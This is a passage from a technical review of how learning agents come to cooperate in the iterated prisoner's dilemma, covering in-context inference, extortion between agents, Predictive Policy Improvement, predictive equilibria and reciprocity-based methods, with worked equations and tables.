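Wolfe and Plotkin's populations are large, but their agents still play in pairs, as do those of Meulemans and colleagues. Larger populations had more predictable outcomes. Under the same conditions, populations of 10 sometimes cooperated and sometimes did not, while populations of 1,000 nearly always ended the same way. The mechanism remains untested in single games with three or more players, such as a shared fishery, where an agent often cannot reward one co-player without also rewarding the others.

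## Cooperation from in-context inference about unknown co-players

The extortion mechanism in the last section needs both naive learners that update often and learning-aware agents that exploit those updates. Weis and colleagues hypothesize that a single agent can be both, because in-context learning can replace the naive learner's weight updates. An agent with a sequence model adapts to its co-player during an episode, which makes it a kind of naive learner that others can extort. Between episodes, training adjusts its weights to reinforce whatever behaviour steered the co-player's adaptation profitably, so on this slower timescale it is a learning-aware agent.

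### Why ordinary training could be enough

COALA-PG needs a special gradient because the benefit of teaching its co-players arrives only in later games. A co-player that learns in context changes its behaviour within the same game, so the benefit is already part of the ordinary return. Weis and colleagues used Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method in which the network also predicts future reward. In its simplest form, the advantage estimate is

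$$A(x_{\le t},a_t)=r_t+\gamma V(x_{\le t+1})-V(x_{\le t})$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the history of the game so far and $V$ is the predicted future reward given that history. Suppose the agent cooperates and receives −1, but the co-player responds by cooperating in three later rounds in which it would otherwise have defected. These are worth 2 each, so $V$ rises by almost 6 and the advantage is positive. The formula contains nothing about the co-player's learning. The network only has to predict, from the history, how the co-player will go on to behave.

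Unlike COALA-PG, this approach doesn't need a supply of new naive learners, because an in-context learner starts every game with an empty memory.

Neither of the study's two training methods accounts for how the agent's behaviour affects the co-player's weights. A2C treats the other agents as part of the environment, as a naive learner does. The agents can therefore learn to shape the fast learning within an episode, but they ignore the slow learning between episodes.

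### The mixed pool

Each game is an IPD of 100 rounds. A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy. The researchers draw each fixed policy's five cooperation probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent receives no label for its co-player, so it has to infer from the moves what it is facing. Its network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with a memory of 128 numbers.

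The researchers devised the second training method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). It trains the network to predict the course of the game and favours actions with higher predicted rewards. PPI builds on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Before PPI agents learn from their own games, their network trains on 200,000 games between pairs of random fixed policies.

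Random policies seldom reward cooperation. Let $p_{DC}$ be a fixed policy's probability of cooperating after it defected and the agent cooperated, and define the other three probabilities in the same way. In the long run, the policy cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds with an agent that always cooperates, and in a share $y$ with an agent that always defects:

$$x=\frac{p_{DC}}{1-p_{CC}+p_{DC}},\qquad y=\frac{p_{DD}}{1-p_{CD}+p_{DD}}$$

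Constant cooperation earns the agent $2x-1$ a round and constant defection earns $2y$, so cooperation does better only if $x-y$ is above 1/2. When co-players' probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, this holds for about 7% of their policies. Averaged over all policies, constant defection earns 1 a round and constant cooperation earns 0, so an agent that could not adapt would do better to defect against everyone. To improve on this, an agent has to recognise during the game which co-players reward cooperation, either generally or in certain situations, so training rewards the network for learning in context.

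### The main result and two ablations

In an experiment with 10 random seeds, both PPI and A2C agents learned to cooperate with other learning agents in the mixed pool. Partway through training, before the agents had settled, two learning agents would each start a game by trying to extort the other, and both then cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected against a fixed policy that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

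Weis and colleagues then ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. In the first, they kept the same pool but told each agent at the start of the game whom it was facing. For a fixed policy, the agent received the logarithms of the policy's exact probabilities. For another learning agent, it received a row of zeros, which no fixed policy could produce. In the second, they removed the fixed policies, so each agent trained only against one other learning agent. They also replaced PPI's pretraining games with random sequences of actions and the corresponding rewards.

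Both ablations led to mutual defection, whether the agents used PPI or A2C. The result of the first ablation is more surprising, because its agents trained with the same co-players in the same proportions as the agents that learned to cooperate.

### Best responses and extortion

The researchers also tested their explanation step by step, as Meulemans and colleagues had done with exact gradients. They first trained agents only against random fixed policies, then tested them against particular fixed strategies. Within the episode, the agents moved towards the most rewarding reply without any change to their weights. The researchers call this an in-context best response.

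Next, they froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen learner cooperate while taking the larger share of the reward. The frozen learner had trained on every kind of memory-one policy, including extortionate ones, and the best reply to an extortionate policy is to cooperate. A new agent could therefore extort it by behaving like one of the harsher policies in the original pool.

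The new agent earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. For comparison, the table shows what an extortioner would earn if the learner always cooperated.

| How often the extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.00 |

A learner can always get at least 0 by defecting, so an extortioner could take at most 1.5 a round from a learner that replies perfectly. The A2C agent's earnings were halfway between fair cooperation and that limit. The PPI agent earned less than the 1 a round it would have got from mutual cooperation. It could still have been extorting its co-player, because an in-context learner needs some rounds to discover that it earns more by cooperating. An extortioner that earned nothing for 25 rounds and 1.2 in each of the remaining 75 would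 also average 0.9.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the gap between the methods may exist because the frozen PPI learner was harder to exploit, or because the A2C agent found a better way to exploit its own learner. Each new agent trained against a learner made with the same method, so the results fit either explanation. Training an A2C agent against the frozen PPI learner would help distinguish them. Weis and colleagues also note that the A2C agent's rewards varied irregularly during the game, which suggests a complicated strategy aimed at the weaknesses of one particular network. The PPI agent's behaviour looked more like regular extortion. Weis and colleagues judged extortion by how the two players shared the reward, whereas Meulemans and colleagues had checked their agents' policies against Press and Dyson's formula.

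### Two extortioners together

In the third test, the researchers took two agents that had learned to extort the frozen learner and trained them against each other. Within a game, each PPI agent responded to the other's extortion by cooperating more. Training then reinforced this change, so later games were more cooperative from the start.

A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, though the design of the test may also have contributed. The A2C extortioners had started from random weights and trained against a single frozen network, so they had never needed to adapt to many kinds of co-player. The PPI agents had at least seen games played by random policies in pretraining. Also, once two extortioners train only with each other, they no longer face the fixed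 policies that made in-context adaptation useful, so they may gradually lose this ability, which had made them open to influence.

The fixed policies are always present in the mixed pool, which may be why A2C agents cooperated there. But the A2C training settings also differed, because the researchers tuned them separately for each experiment. The bonus for unpredictable actions was ten times as large in the mixed pool as in the test with two extortioners. A larger bonus keeps agents trying both actions, which could itself prevent a slide into permanent defection. The paper lists the chosen settings for the three tests and the mixed pool but gives no separate ones for the ablations. If the ablations used the mixed-pool settings, some of the difference between cooperation and defection could come from tuning.

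### What the ablations isolate

Weis and colleagues conclude from the ablations that in-context inference is critical for cooperation. However, the first ablation both removed the agent's need to infer a fixed policy's probabilities and let it know for certain when it was facing another learner. The agent can then use a separate strategy against other learners, so what it learns from the fixed policies doesn't have to affect how it treats them. Games between learners then become ordinary training between naive learners, which usually ends in defection.

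A more selective test would tell the agent only whether its co-player was fixed or learning. The agent would still have to infer each fixed policy from its moves, so it would keep its ability to learn in context. If cooperation still broke down, that would show that it requires uncertainty about the co-player's type, not just the ability to infer its strategy. The opposite test would hide the type but make inference easier, for example by using only two or three fixed policies.

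Economists had shown long before that uncertainty about a co-player's type can sustain cooperation between selfish players. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a prisoners' dilemma with a known number of rounds. If both players are rational and this is common knowledge, they defect throughout. Both defect in the last round because defecting gives a higher payoff and there are no later rounds to affect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they also defect in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

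Now suppose that one player thinks there is a small probability $\delta$ that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player is in fact rational, defecting after its co-player has cooperated would give this away, and both would then defect until the end. It does better to imitate tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain. For the payoffs in the IPD table, the proof guarantees this as long as more than

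$$\frac{8}{\delta}+2$$

rounds are left. With a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, that means more than 82 rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation could last much longer than the proof guarantees.

This theory predicts both ablation results without any reference to learning. Telling the agents whom they face, or removing the fixed policies, makes it common knowledge that both players in a game between learners are self-interested, so both should defect. The theory does not apply exactly to the mixed pool, where policies close to tit-for-tat are very rare. Weis and colleagues also argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to treat the game as endless. The networks receive no round number, although a recurrent network can in principle keep count. Ending each game at a random point would have ruled out reasoning back from the last round.

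The two explanations overlap, because a player that imitates tit-for-tat to influence its co-player's beliefs is shaping a co-player that learns within the game. But they make different predictions about two extortioners that train only with each other. On the economists' account, a game with a known end should return to defection, because the players are no longer uncertain about their co-player's type. On Weis and colleagues' account, the extortioners should push each other towards cooperation. The PPI agents did so, which is the best evidence that the learning process itself matters. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later returned to defection.

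The second ablation also does not isolate the effect of variety, because it removed every co-player that reliably rewarded cooperation. For PPI, it changed the pretraining data as well. A2C ended in defection without that change, so the pretraining data cannot be the only explanation. Neither ablation shows how much variety is needed or which policies in the pool lead to cooperation.

### Is the pool a hidden form of shaping?

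Weis and colleagues add no shaping term to the agents' objective. Each agent maximises its own reward using A2C, a general-purpose algorithm with nothing specific to social dilemmas. This approach builds in less about co-players than LOQA or Advantage Alignment, whose update rules include a model of how co-players respond, and less than COALA-PG, which requires information about when a co-player updates.

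The researchers did, however, choose the pool by hand, along with the equal split between learners and fixed policies and the games used to pretrain PPI. These choices could have some of the same effect as the shaping term in other methods. Suppose they had drawn the fixed policies' probabilities from between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of between 0 and 1. The co-players would still differ from one another, but no fixed policy would respond strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so constant defection would be the best reply to all of them. Agents would have nothing to gain from adapting, so nobody could extort them, and by the researchers' explanation they should end up defecting against each other. Besides being diverse, the pool must therefore include co-players that call for different replies, and cooperation must be worthwhile with some of them.

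Choosing a pool is still a weaker intervention than choosing an objective, since the same pool led to defection in the first ablation, where agents could identify their co-players. Uniform sampling is also fairly neutral, and seldom produces a policy that rewards constant cooperation. The objection would be much stronger if half the pool had played tit-for-tat.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, had already produced cooperation by changing the training conditions. He trained recurrent networks with PPO on the same game with all payoffs doubled. At the start of each episode, he randomly set how much of their reward the agents would share and gave each agent only a noisy signal of the amount. An agent could not be sure whether the other was a friend or a rival, so it had an incentive to respond to the other's behaviour.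 When tested without reward sharing, these agents cooperated with copies of themselves and punished defectors, while agents trained on purely selfish rewards defected.

Baker's study also supports the view that uncertainty matters, because reciprocity never developed when teammates knew they shared rewards equally. His method intervenes more than a pool of fixed policies does, since his agents often had a direct stake in each other's reward during training, while those in the experiment by Weis and colleagues never did. Baker also suggested that training an agent against an equal mixture of constant defectors and tit-for-tat players would teach it to follow its co-player's lead. Comparing this simpler mixture with the random pool would show whether agents need a wide range of policies or only a few contrasting ones.

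Other recent methods also rely on hand-set mixtures of co-players. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS with 40% self-play, 40% naive learners and 20% fixed policies, with the fixed policies split equally between near-constant cooperators and near-constant defectors. Someone always has to choose an agent's training co-players, and a simulation has no natural default. Self-play is also a choice of pool, and in the IPD it usually leads to defection. Weis and colleagues tested an equal split and a pool with no fixed policies, but no intermediate proportions or other ranges of policies, so their experiment does not show how sensitive the result is to the choice of pool.

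Weis and colleagues nevertheless describe their approach as a scalable path to cooperation. They point out that large language models already learn in context and train on varied tasks and behaviours, so a suitable mix of co-players might not have to be specially built. That depends on whether the co-players these models meet reward cooperation, and whether the models adapt to them as the small networks did.

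### What one small game can show

The experiments use a two-player, two-action game in which both players see every move as it was intended, so a single defection is easy to notice and answer. In CleanUp-lite, an agent would instead have to judge from many small movements whether its co-player was doing its share of the work. The fixed co-players' policies were also especially easy to infer, because four numbers describe how a memory-one policy responds after the first round, and an agent has 99 more rounds to estimate them.

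Mistakes could cause particular trouble for agents that infer each other's intentions. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) examined players whose moves sometimes differed from what they intended. Each agent kept a running estimate of how its co-player behaved. An accidental defection could convince one agent that the other had turned hostile, and it would retaliate. The other agent correctly recognised the retaliation as deliberate and retaliated in turn. The paper calls the resulting spiral "not a failure of inference but a consequence of its accuracy". The spiral did not develop against a fixed tit-for-tat player, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs that a mistake could change.

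The paper explains the collapse by how likely mutual cooperation is to last. If cooperation survives each round with probability $p$, it survives $h$ more rounds with probability $p^h$. The chance of lasting 10 rounds is 60% at $p=0.95$ but 11% at $p=0.8$, so a moderate loss of trust can make cooperation no longer worthwhile. Against tit-for-tat, $p$ stays high, but two agents that infer each other's intentions lower it for each other. These agents used explicit statistical estimates instead of trained recurrent networks, and training in a noisy game might teach a network to be more forgiving. Still, the result shows that success in a noise-free game does not guarantee success when moves can go wrong.

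Weis and colleagues also did not report games between agents from separate training runs, or between PPI and A2C agents. They measured cooperation only between agents that had developed together. Two such agents may have come to rely on the same opening moves to recognise each other, and an agent from another run might mistake those moves for a random fixed policy and defect. The study's starting point was cooperation between independent agents, so pairing agents from different runs or algorithms would be a natural next test.

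No independent group appears to have replicated the experiment. Lee and colleagues cite its method in their November 2026 paper as one of several that keep the whole learning algorithm inside a network, but did not include it in their tournament.

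## Predictive Policy Improvement and its equilibria

Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which Weis and colleagues tested alongside A2C, chooses actions by simulating how the game might continue. Unlike A2C, it comes with an analysis of where its training can settle.

### One model for predicting and acting

A PPI agent has a single recurrent network that predicts every next item in the record of a game, including the agent's observations, its rewards and its own actions. The predicted observations and rewards make the network a world model, which the agent can use to simulate what might happen next. The predicted actions serve as a prior for the policy, because they give the probability of each move based on how the agent has played before. Training works as follows:

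1. Simulate 200,000 games of 100 rounds between pairs of random memory-one policies.
2. Give the network new random weights and train it on all the games collected so far, going through them ten times.
3. Play 20,000 new games against the co-players in the pool. Before each move, use the network to simulate the next 15 rounds many times for each possible action. The average total reward is that action's estimated Q-value. Raise the prior probability of actions with high Q-values, lower that of the others, and draw the move from the result.
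4. Add the new games to the collection and return to step 2, for 30 phases in all.

The network's last round of training uses 780,000 games. About a quarter are the original games between random policies, and the rest come from successive versions of the agent. To predict the next action, the network therefore has to infer from the history both which policy it is following and what kind of co-player it faces.

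If co-players in earlier games became more cooperative after the agent cooperated, the simulated games will include this response. But a PPI agent ignores rewards more than 15 rounds away, which may limit how patiently it can teach.

### Reweighting the actions

Let $p(a\mid h)$ be the network's predicted probability of action $a$ after history $h$. The agent plays the improved policy

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{p(a\mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a')\big)}$$

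where $\beta$ determines how strongly the Q-values affect the choice. Suppose that the network gives both actions a 50% chance, and that the simulated games earn 10 points on average after cooperating and 5 after defecting. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in the paper, the two weights are $0.5\,e^{0.10}=0.553$ and $0.5\,e^{0.05}=0.526$. Dividing by their sum gives cooperation a probability of 51.2%. Larger values of $\beta$ would have a much greater effect:

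| $\beta$ | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 99.3% |

The published value of $\beta$, 0.01, is surprisingly small. If the gap stayed at 5 points and every new network copied the latest policy exactly, the probability of cooperating would reach only 60% after eight phases. Training on all the older games as well would slow the increase further. Yet by the eighth phase, the agents in the experiment defected at a high rate against fixed policies that did not resemble tit-for-tat. The researchers may have rescaled the rewards, or 0.01 may be the temperature $1/\beta$, which would make $\beta$ equal to 100. Anyone reproducing the method would have to resolve this first.

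PPI is a variant of maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). Both methods maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and they alternate between reweighting the prior and training a network to match the result. The penalty has weight $1/\beta$, so a small $\beta$ keeps each update close to the prior. MPO normally trains a separate network to estimate Q-values from the current state, whereas PPI estimates them by simulating games from the full history. PPI also collects its data with the reweighted policy instead of the network's own predictions.

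### The feedback loop

Weis and colleagues point out that PPI's predictions can change what they predict, just as a traffic forecast can change the traffic if drivers act on it. The network determines the agent's policy, the policies of all the agents determine which games they play, and those games determine what the network learns next.

Write $\theta_i$ for the weights of agent $i$'s network, $\theta$ for the weights of all the agents' networks together, and $P(\cdot\,;\theta)$ for the distribution of games that the resulting policies produce. Each agent looks for the weights that minimise

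$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(h_i;\theta)\,\|\,p_{\theta_i}(h_i)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the network's predictions are from the actual distribution of agent $i$'s histories $h_i$, and is zero only if they match. While fitting its network, the agent treats the games as fixed, even though different weights would have led to different games.

A predictive equilibrium is a point at which this loop can come to rest. Weis and colleagues define three versions:

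| Equilibrium | Definition | Does one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Global | No other weights would let any agent predict the current games better | Not always |
| Local | No agent can improve its predictions by a small change in its weights, to first order | Yes, under the assumptions below |
| Mixed | Each agent averages the predictions of many networks, and no other average would predict better | Yes, under the assumptions below |

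A global equilibrium may not exist, because the best weights can jump when the data change slightly, and the standard existence proofs require them to change continuously. The local version avoids this problem by allowing only small adjustments, like those gradient descent makes during training.

The proof that local equilibria exist assumes that the set of allowed weights is closed, bounded and convex (any point between two allowed points is also allowed), and that the gradient changes continuously with the weights. It considers a procedure in which every agent takes one gradient step, and any weights that leave the allowed set are moved back to the nearest point in it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this procedure leaves at least one setting of the weights unchanged, and that setting is a local equilibrium. Because local equilibrium is a condition on first derivatives, it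 can also hold where the predictions are poor.

For mixed equilibria, the allowed weights need not form a convex set, but the prediction error has to be finite and change continuously. The proof uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces. The proof constructs a procedure that shifts each agent towards averages that predict the current games better. Suppose this procedure left an agent's average unchanged even though a better one existed. The agent's average would then be a blend of averages that each predict better than it does. But a blend's KL divergence is never higher than the mean divergence of its parts, so the agent's average would predict better than itself, which is impossible. Therefore, if the procedure leaves an agent's average unchanged, no better one exists.

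A global equilibrium also exists if, for any two networks, some third network makes exactly their blended predictions. Real networks have limited capacity and satisfy this condition only approximately, but Weis and colleagues argue that larger ones come closer.

These theorems do not show that training will reach an equilibrium. They also describe a slightly different algorithm, in which each network fits only the games its current policies produce, whereas PPI also trains on all past games. The theorems also allow constant defection. If both networks predict it with certainty, reweighting cannot bring cooperation back, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The agents then defect, as predicted. The explanation for cooperation must therefore lie in the training process and its pool of co-players.

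### Agents that predict themselves

PPI is a practical approximation of an idealised agent from the theory of embedded universal predictive intelligence (MUPI). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from the problem that an agent predicting its co-player must also predict what the co-player predicts about it, and so on without end. LOLA stops this regress by assuming the co-player is naive. The aim of MUPI is to find predictions that remain correct when every agent reasons the same way.

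Standard theories of a rational agent separate the agent from its environment. A MUPI agent instead considers many possible "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything around it. It gives each universe $\lambda$ a probability $w$ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its prediction of the next observation $e$, after history $h$ and its own action $a$, is

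$$\rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

The weights $w(\lambda\mid h,a)$ depend on the agent's latest action as well as on the history. An agent that is unsure of its own policy learns about itself when it acts, and also about its co-player if the two may be similar. Choosing actions on this basis is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an action is good if learning that one had taken it would be good news. In the more orthodox causal decision theory, only the action's effects matter.

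A Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate over time if it gives the true universe nonzero probability from the start, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains the agent itself and other agents that reason about it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include an environment containing a second AIXI agent. MUPI adds a hypothetical oracle that programs can query about the predictor's own predictions. The paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists mathematically, although no computer could run it.

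### Subjective embedded equilibrium

When MUPI agents with a grain of truth play a repeated game, their behaviour approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. This is a set of policies and predictive models, one of each per agent, that satisfies two conditions:

- Each agent's policy earns the most reward possible according to its own model.
- Each agent's model correctly predicts the games that the agents actually play.

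The model can be wrong about what would follow an action the agent never takes, because no observation contradicts it. A Nash equilibrium instead depends on the co-players' real policies, which stay the same if the agent deviates.

The difference appears in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where a player cannot reward or punish the other later. Suppose each agent's model assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to mutual cooperation, $\varepsilon$ to mutual defection and zero to the other two outcomes. Each agent then expects its co-player to make the same choice it does, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

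| Agent's action | Payoff if the co-player cooperates regardless | Payoff the agent's model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Each agent does best by cooperating, according to its model, so both cooperate. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, their models correctly predict that they will. Mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would earn 2 by defecting if the other still cooperated. This form of cooperation would disappear if the agents' models treated the two simultaneous moves as independent.

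*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also shows how two identical agents could come to hold such beliefs. They play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so they have no reason to reciprocate or shape each other. Each begins with a probability $\alpha$ that the co-player is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the co-player's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from this prior would defect in $k$ consecutive rounds of mutual defection. The probability of facing a copy after those rounds is

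$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

The probability that the other player is a copy of the agent rises over time because two unrelated policies become less likely to have made the same moves. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player is a copy and 1 less if it is independent, so the agent cooperates once the probability of a copy exceeds one half.

Suppose that 5% of policies always defect and that half of the remaining ones drop out in each round, so $m_k=0.05+0.95/2^k$. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the probability that the other agent is a copy rises to 40% after three rounds and just over 50% after four, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If $\alpha$ is 4%, the probability never rises above about 45%, and they defect forever. The outcome therefore depends on the prior $\alpha$. The paper argues that the prior should favour copies because the description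 of two identical agents is about half as long as that of two different ones. A high prior might be reasonable for AI agents built on the same base model, for example.

When agents also have to learn which rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies can be part of a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs, so the concept does not predict cooperation in general. For example, an agent that is convinced any departure from constant defection would be disastrous will never cooperate, and so will never discover its mistake. According to the paper, agents need to explore to escape such beliefs, but random exploration can be unsafe.

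### How closely PPI fits the theory

Weis and colleagues link the two theories for the case where every agent's network predicts the current games perfectly. They call this case a perfect predictive equilibrium and prove that it is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the prior already matches the policy, reweighting must leave the prior unchanged, so all the actions an agent takes in a given situation must have the same Q-value. For actions the agent never takes, the proof assumes that the agent expects the worst possible reward from then on, which makes avoiding them rational. This expectation is consistent with the data, but a trained network may not predict this.

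The perfect case is also hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind the existence proofs. A network with bounded weights and a softmax output gives every action some probability, so reweighting would leave its policy unchanged only if all actions were equally good in every possible situation. Such a network can come close to constant cooperation or constant defection, but its predictions will always give the favored action slightly less probability than the reweighted policy does.

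The ideal agent performs exact Bayesian inference over one unbroken lifetime, while a PPI network learns by gradient descent from many separate games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that a network trained on past data may fail to anticipate a future that differs from it.

PPI agents could in principle cooperate because they are similar to their co-players, as well as through mutual extortion. The network receives the agent's own choice before it predicts both players' moves in that round. If the training games come from several phases in which both learners changed together, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its co-player is cooperating too. Similarity does not seem to have been enough in practice, because PPI agents that trained only with another PPI learner ended in mutual defection. A2C agents also cooperated in the mixed pool, without such a world model.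 Researchers could measure the effect of similarity directly by hiding the agent's latest action from the network when it predicts the co-player's simultaneous move, and checking whether cooperation declines.

### In-context learning as mirror descent

*Attention as Natural Gradient*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes an account of how a transformer might infer a co-player's strategy. It interprets the process as mirror descent, a method for adjusting a set of probabilities in small steps. Each step multiplies every probability $w_k$ by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

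$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\,e^{\eta g_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta g_j}}$$

Here $g_k$ measures how much a higher $w_k$ would improve the objective, and $\eta$ is the step size. PPI's reweighting has the same form, with actions in place of $k$ and Q-values in place of $g_k$. In the position paper, the probabilities instead describe which type of co-player the agent is facing.

Suppose an agent believes its co-player is equally likely to be a type that cooperates 90% of the time or a type that cooperates 10% of the time, and then sees it cooperate. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the cooperative type from 50% to 90%. One mirror-descent step that makes the observed move more likely only approximates this update. In that step, $g_k$ is the type's probability of cooperating divided by the overall probability of 0.5, which gives 1.8 for the cooperative type and 0.2 for the other. With $\eta=1$,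 the probability of the cooperative type rises to 83%.

The position paper suggests that each attention layer, the part of a transformer that weights earlier inputs, performs an update of this kind. In this account, the attention weights are the updated probabilities, and the points where the process settles are predictive equilibria. If this is right, training a transformer to predict games with varied co-players could be enough for it to learn to reason about those co-players.

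The mathematical support comes from *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026). The paper constructs a three-layer transformer that performs exactly one step of mirror descent and proves that the result is a first-order approximation of the Bayes-optimal prediction. Transformers trained from scratch closely matched the construction, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

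Their theorem, however, is about predicting sequences, not playing games. The hidden variable in their model determines which earlier items in a sequence influence the next one, and the transformer has to estimate how much weight to give each position. The position paper adds the step of treating that variable as a co-player's type. The construction also needs three layers for a single update, so it does not establish that every attention layer performs one. Unlike a co-player, who reacts to what the agent does, the sequences in the theorem do not react to the transformer's predictions.

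The link to predictive equilibria needs a further argument. Mirror descent here changes an agent's beliefs during a game while its weights stay fixed, whereas a predictive equilibrium concerns the weights after repeated rounds of play and retraining. The account also cannot directly explain the cooperation that Weis and colleagues observed, since their agents used recurrent networks without attention. Even a transformer that inferred its co-player's type perfectly would need something like PPI's reweighting to use that knowledge to choose rewarding actions.

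## Cooperation from a learned model of the co-player's response

A PPI agent learns to predict everything in a game, and its design doesn't specify how it should treat its co-player. Other methods give the agent a narrower model of how one player's action affects the other, and specify in advance how the agent should use it. Like LOQA, these methods don't model how the co-player updates its weights.

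### Reciprocator: a reward for repaying influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, give an agent extra reward for answering its co-player in kind. The agent, called a Reciprocator, estimates how much each of the co-player's actions changed its own prospects. This "value influence" compares the action the co-player took with the average of those it might have taken:

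$$VI_{2\to1}(s,a,b)=Q^1(s,a,b)-\sum_{b'}\pi^2(b'\mid s)\,Q^1(s,a,b')$$

The agent calculates its own influence on the co-player, $VI_{1\to2}$, in the same way and keeps a running balance:

$$B_t=B_{t-1}+VI_{2\to1}-VI_{1\to2}$$

The agent's extra reward in round $t$ is $B_{t-1}$ times its influence on the co-player in that round. The agent therefore earns extra reward by helping a co-player that has done more good than it has received, and by harming one that has done less.

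Suppose two players in the IPD still choose at random, and that only immediate payoffs count. Cooperating then has an influence of +1 on the other player, and defecting has an influence of −1. If the co-player cooperated while the agent defected, the balance is 2, so the agent gains an extra 2 for cooperating in the next round and loses 2 for defecting. If the agent cooperated while the co-player defected, the balance is −2, so the agent loses 2 for cooperating and gains 2 for defecting. After mutual cooperation the balance is 0, so there is no extra reward. Advantage Alignment multiplies similar quantities but doesn't subtract the agent's own past influence on the co-player, so it can keep reinforcing cooperation when the balance is 0.

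In the IPD with exact gradients, a Reciprocator scored 0.97 a round against a naive learner, which scored 0.94. M-FOS scored slightly higher than the Reciprocator when the two played each other, 1.02 to 0.94. In the Coin Game, two Reciprocators training together learned to collect mostly their own coins, without the practice runs against restarted co-players that M-FOS needs.

When the agents had to learn from sampled games, the Reciprocator's cooperation with a naive learner rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that a co-player that always cooperates never does better than its own average, so its measured influence falls to zero. The Reciprocator then begins to exploit the learner, until the learner's defections restore the extra reward. The researchers chose the weight of this reward by hand, using 5 in the IPD and 1 in the Coin Game. The agent also has to see its co-player's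 rewards. Lee and colleagues could reproduce the method only with its released code, not with the published formula. It came seventh of nine in their IPD tournament.

The agent's reward here explicitly includes an incentive to reciprocate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the objection that two agents with this reward are effectively playing a cooperative game. They reply that the reward encourages shaping, which can be cooperative, rather than cooperation as such. The formula supports them insofar as it also rewards retaliation. A selfish player would have reason to adopt the rule against a naive learner, since it raised the player's ordinary reward to 0.97, while two naive learners earn almost nothing. But the agent did not discover this reason itself. Training only taught it how to satisfy a preference for reciprocity that the researchers had built into its reward.

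### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation: the view from the other seat

In Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), the agent estimates the co-player's interests without using the co-player's rewards, by modelling itself in the co-player's place (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*).

The agent first learns to predict the co-player's move. A recurrent network summarises the game so far in a hidden variable $z$, and a second network takes $z$, the state and one of the agent's possible actions $a$, and outputs the probabilities of the co-player's actions. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises sudden changes in $z$. Write $\hat b(a)$ for the predicted move. The agent then uses its own Q-function twice, the second time with the two players' actions exchanged:

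$$Q^C(s,a,b)=Q(s,a,b)+\alpha_C\,Q\big(s,\hat b(a),a\big)$$

$$Q^D(s,a,b)=Q(s,a,b)-\alpha_D\,Q\big(s,\hat b(a),a\big)$$

The agent trains a cooperative policy on $Q^C$ and a punishing policy on $Q^D$. The weights $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_D$ determine how much the co-player's estimated interests count.

In the paper's version of the IPD, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both weights are 1, only the current round counts, and the agent predicts a 50% chance that its co-player will cooperate, whatever the agent itself does.

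| Agent's action | Own value | Value from the other seat | $Q^C$ | $Q^D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Defect | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

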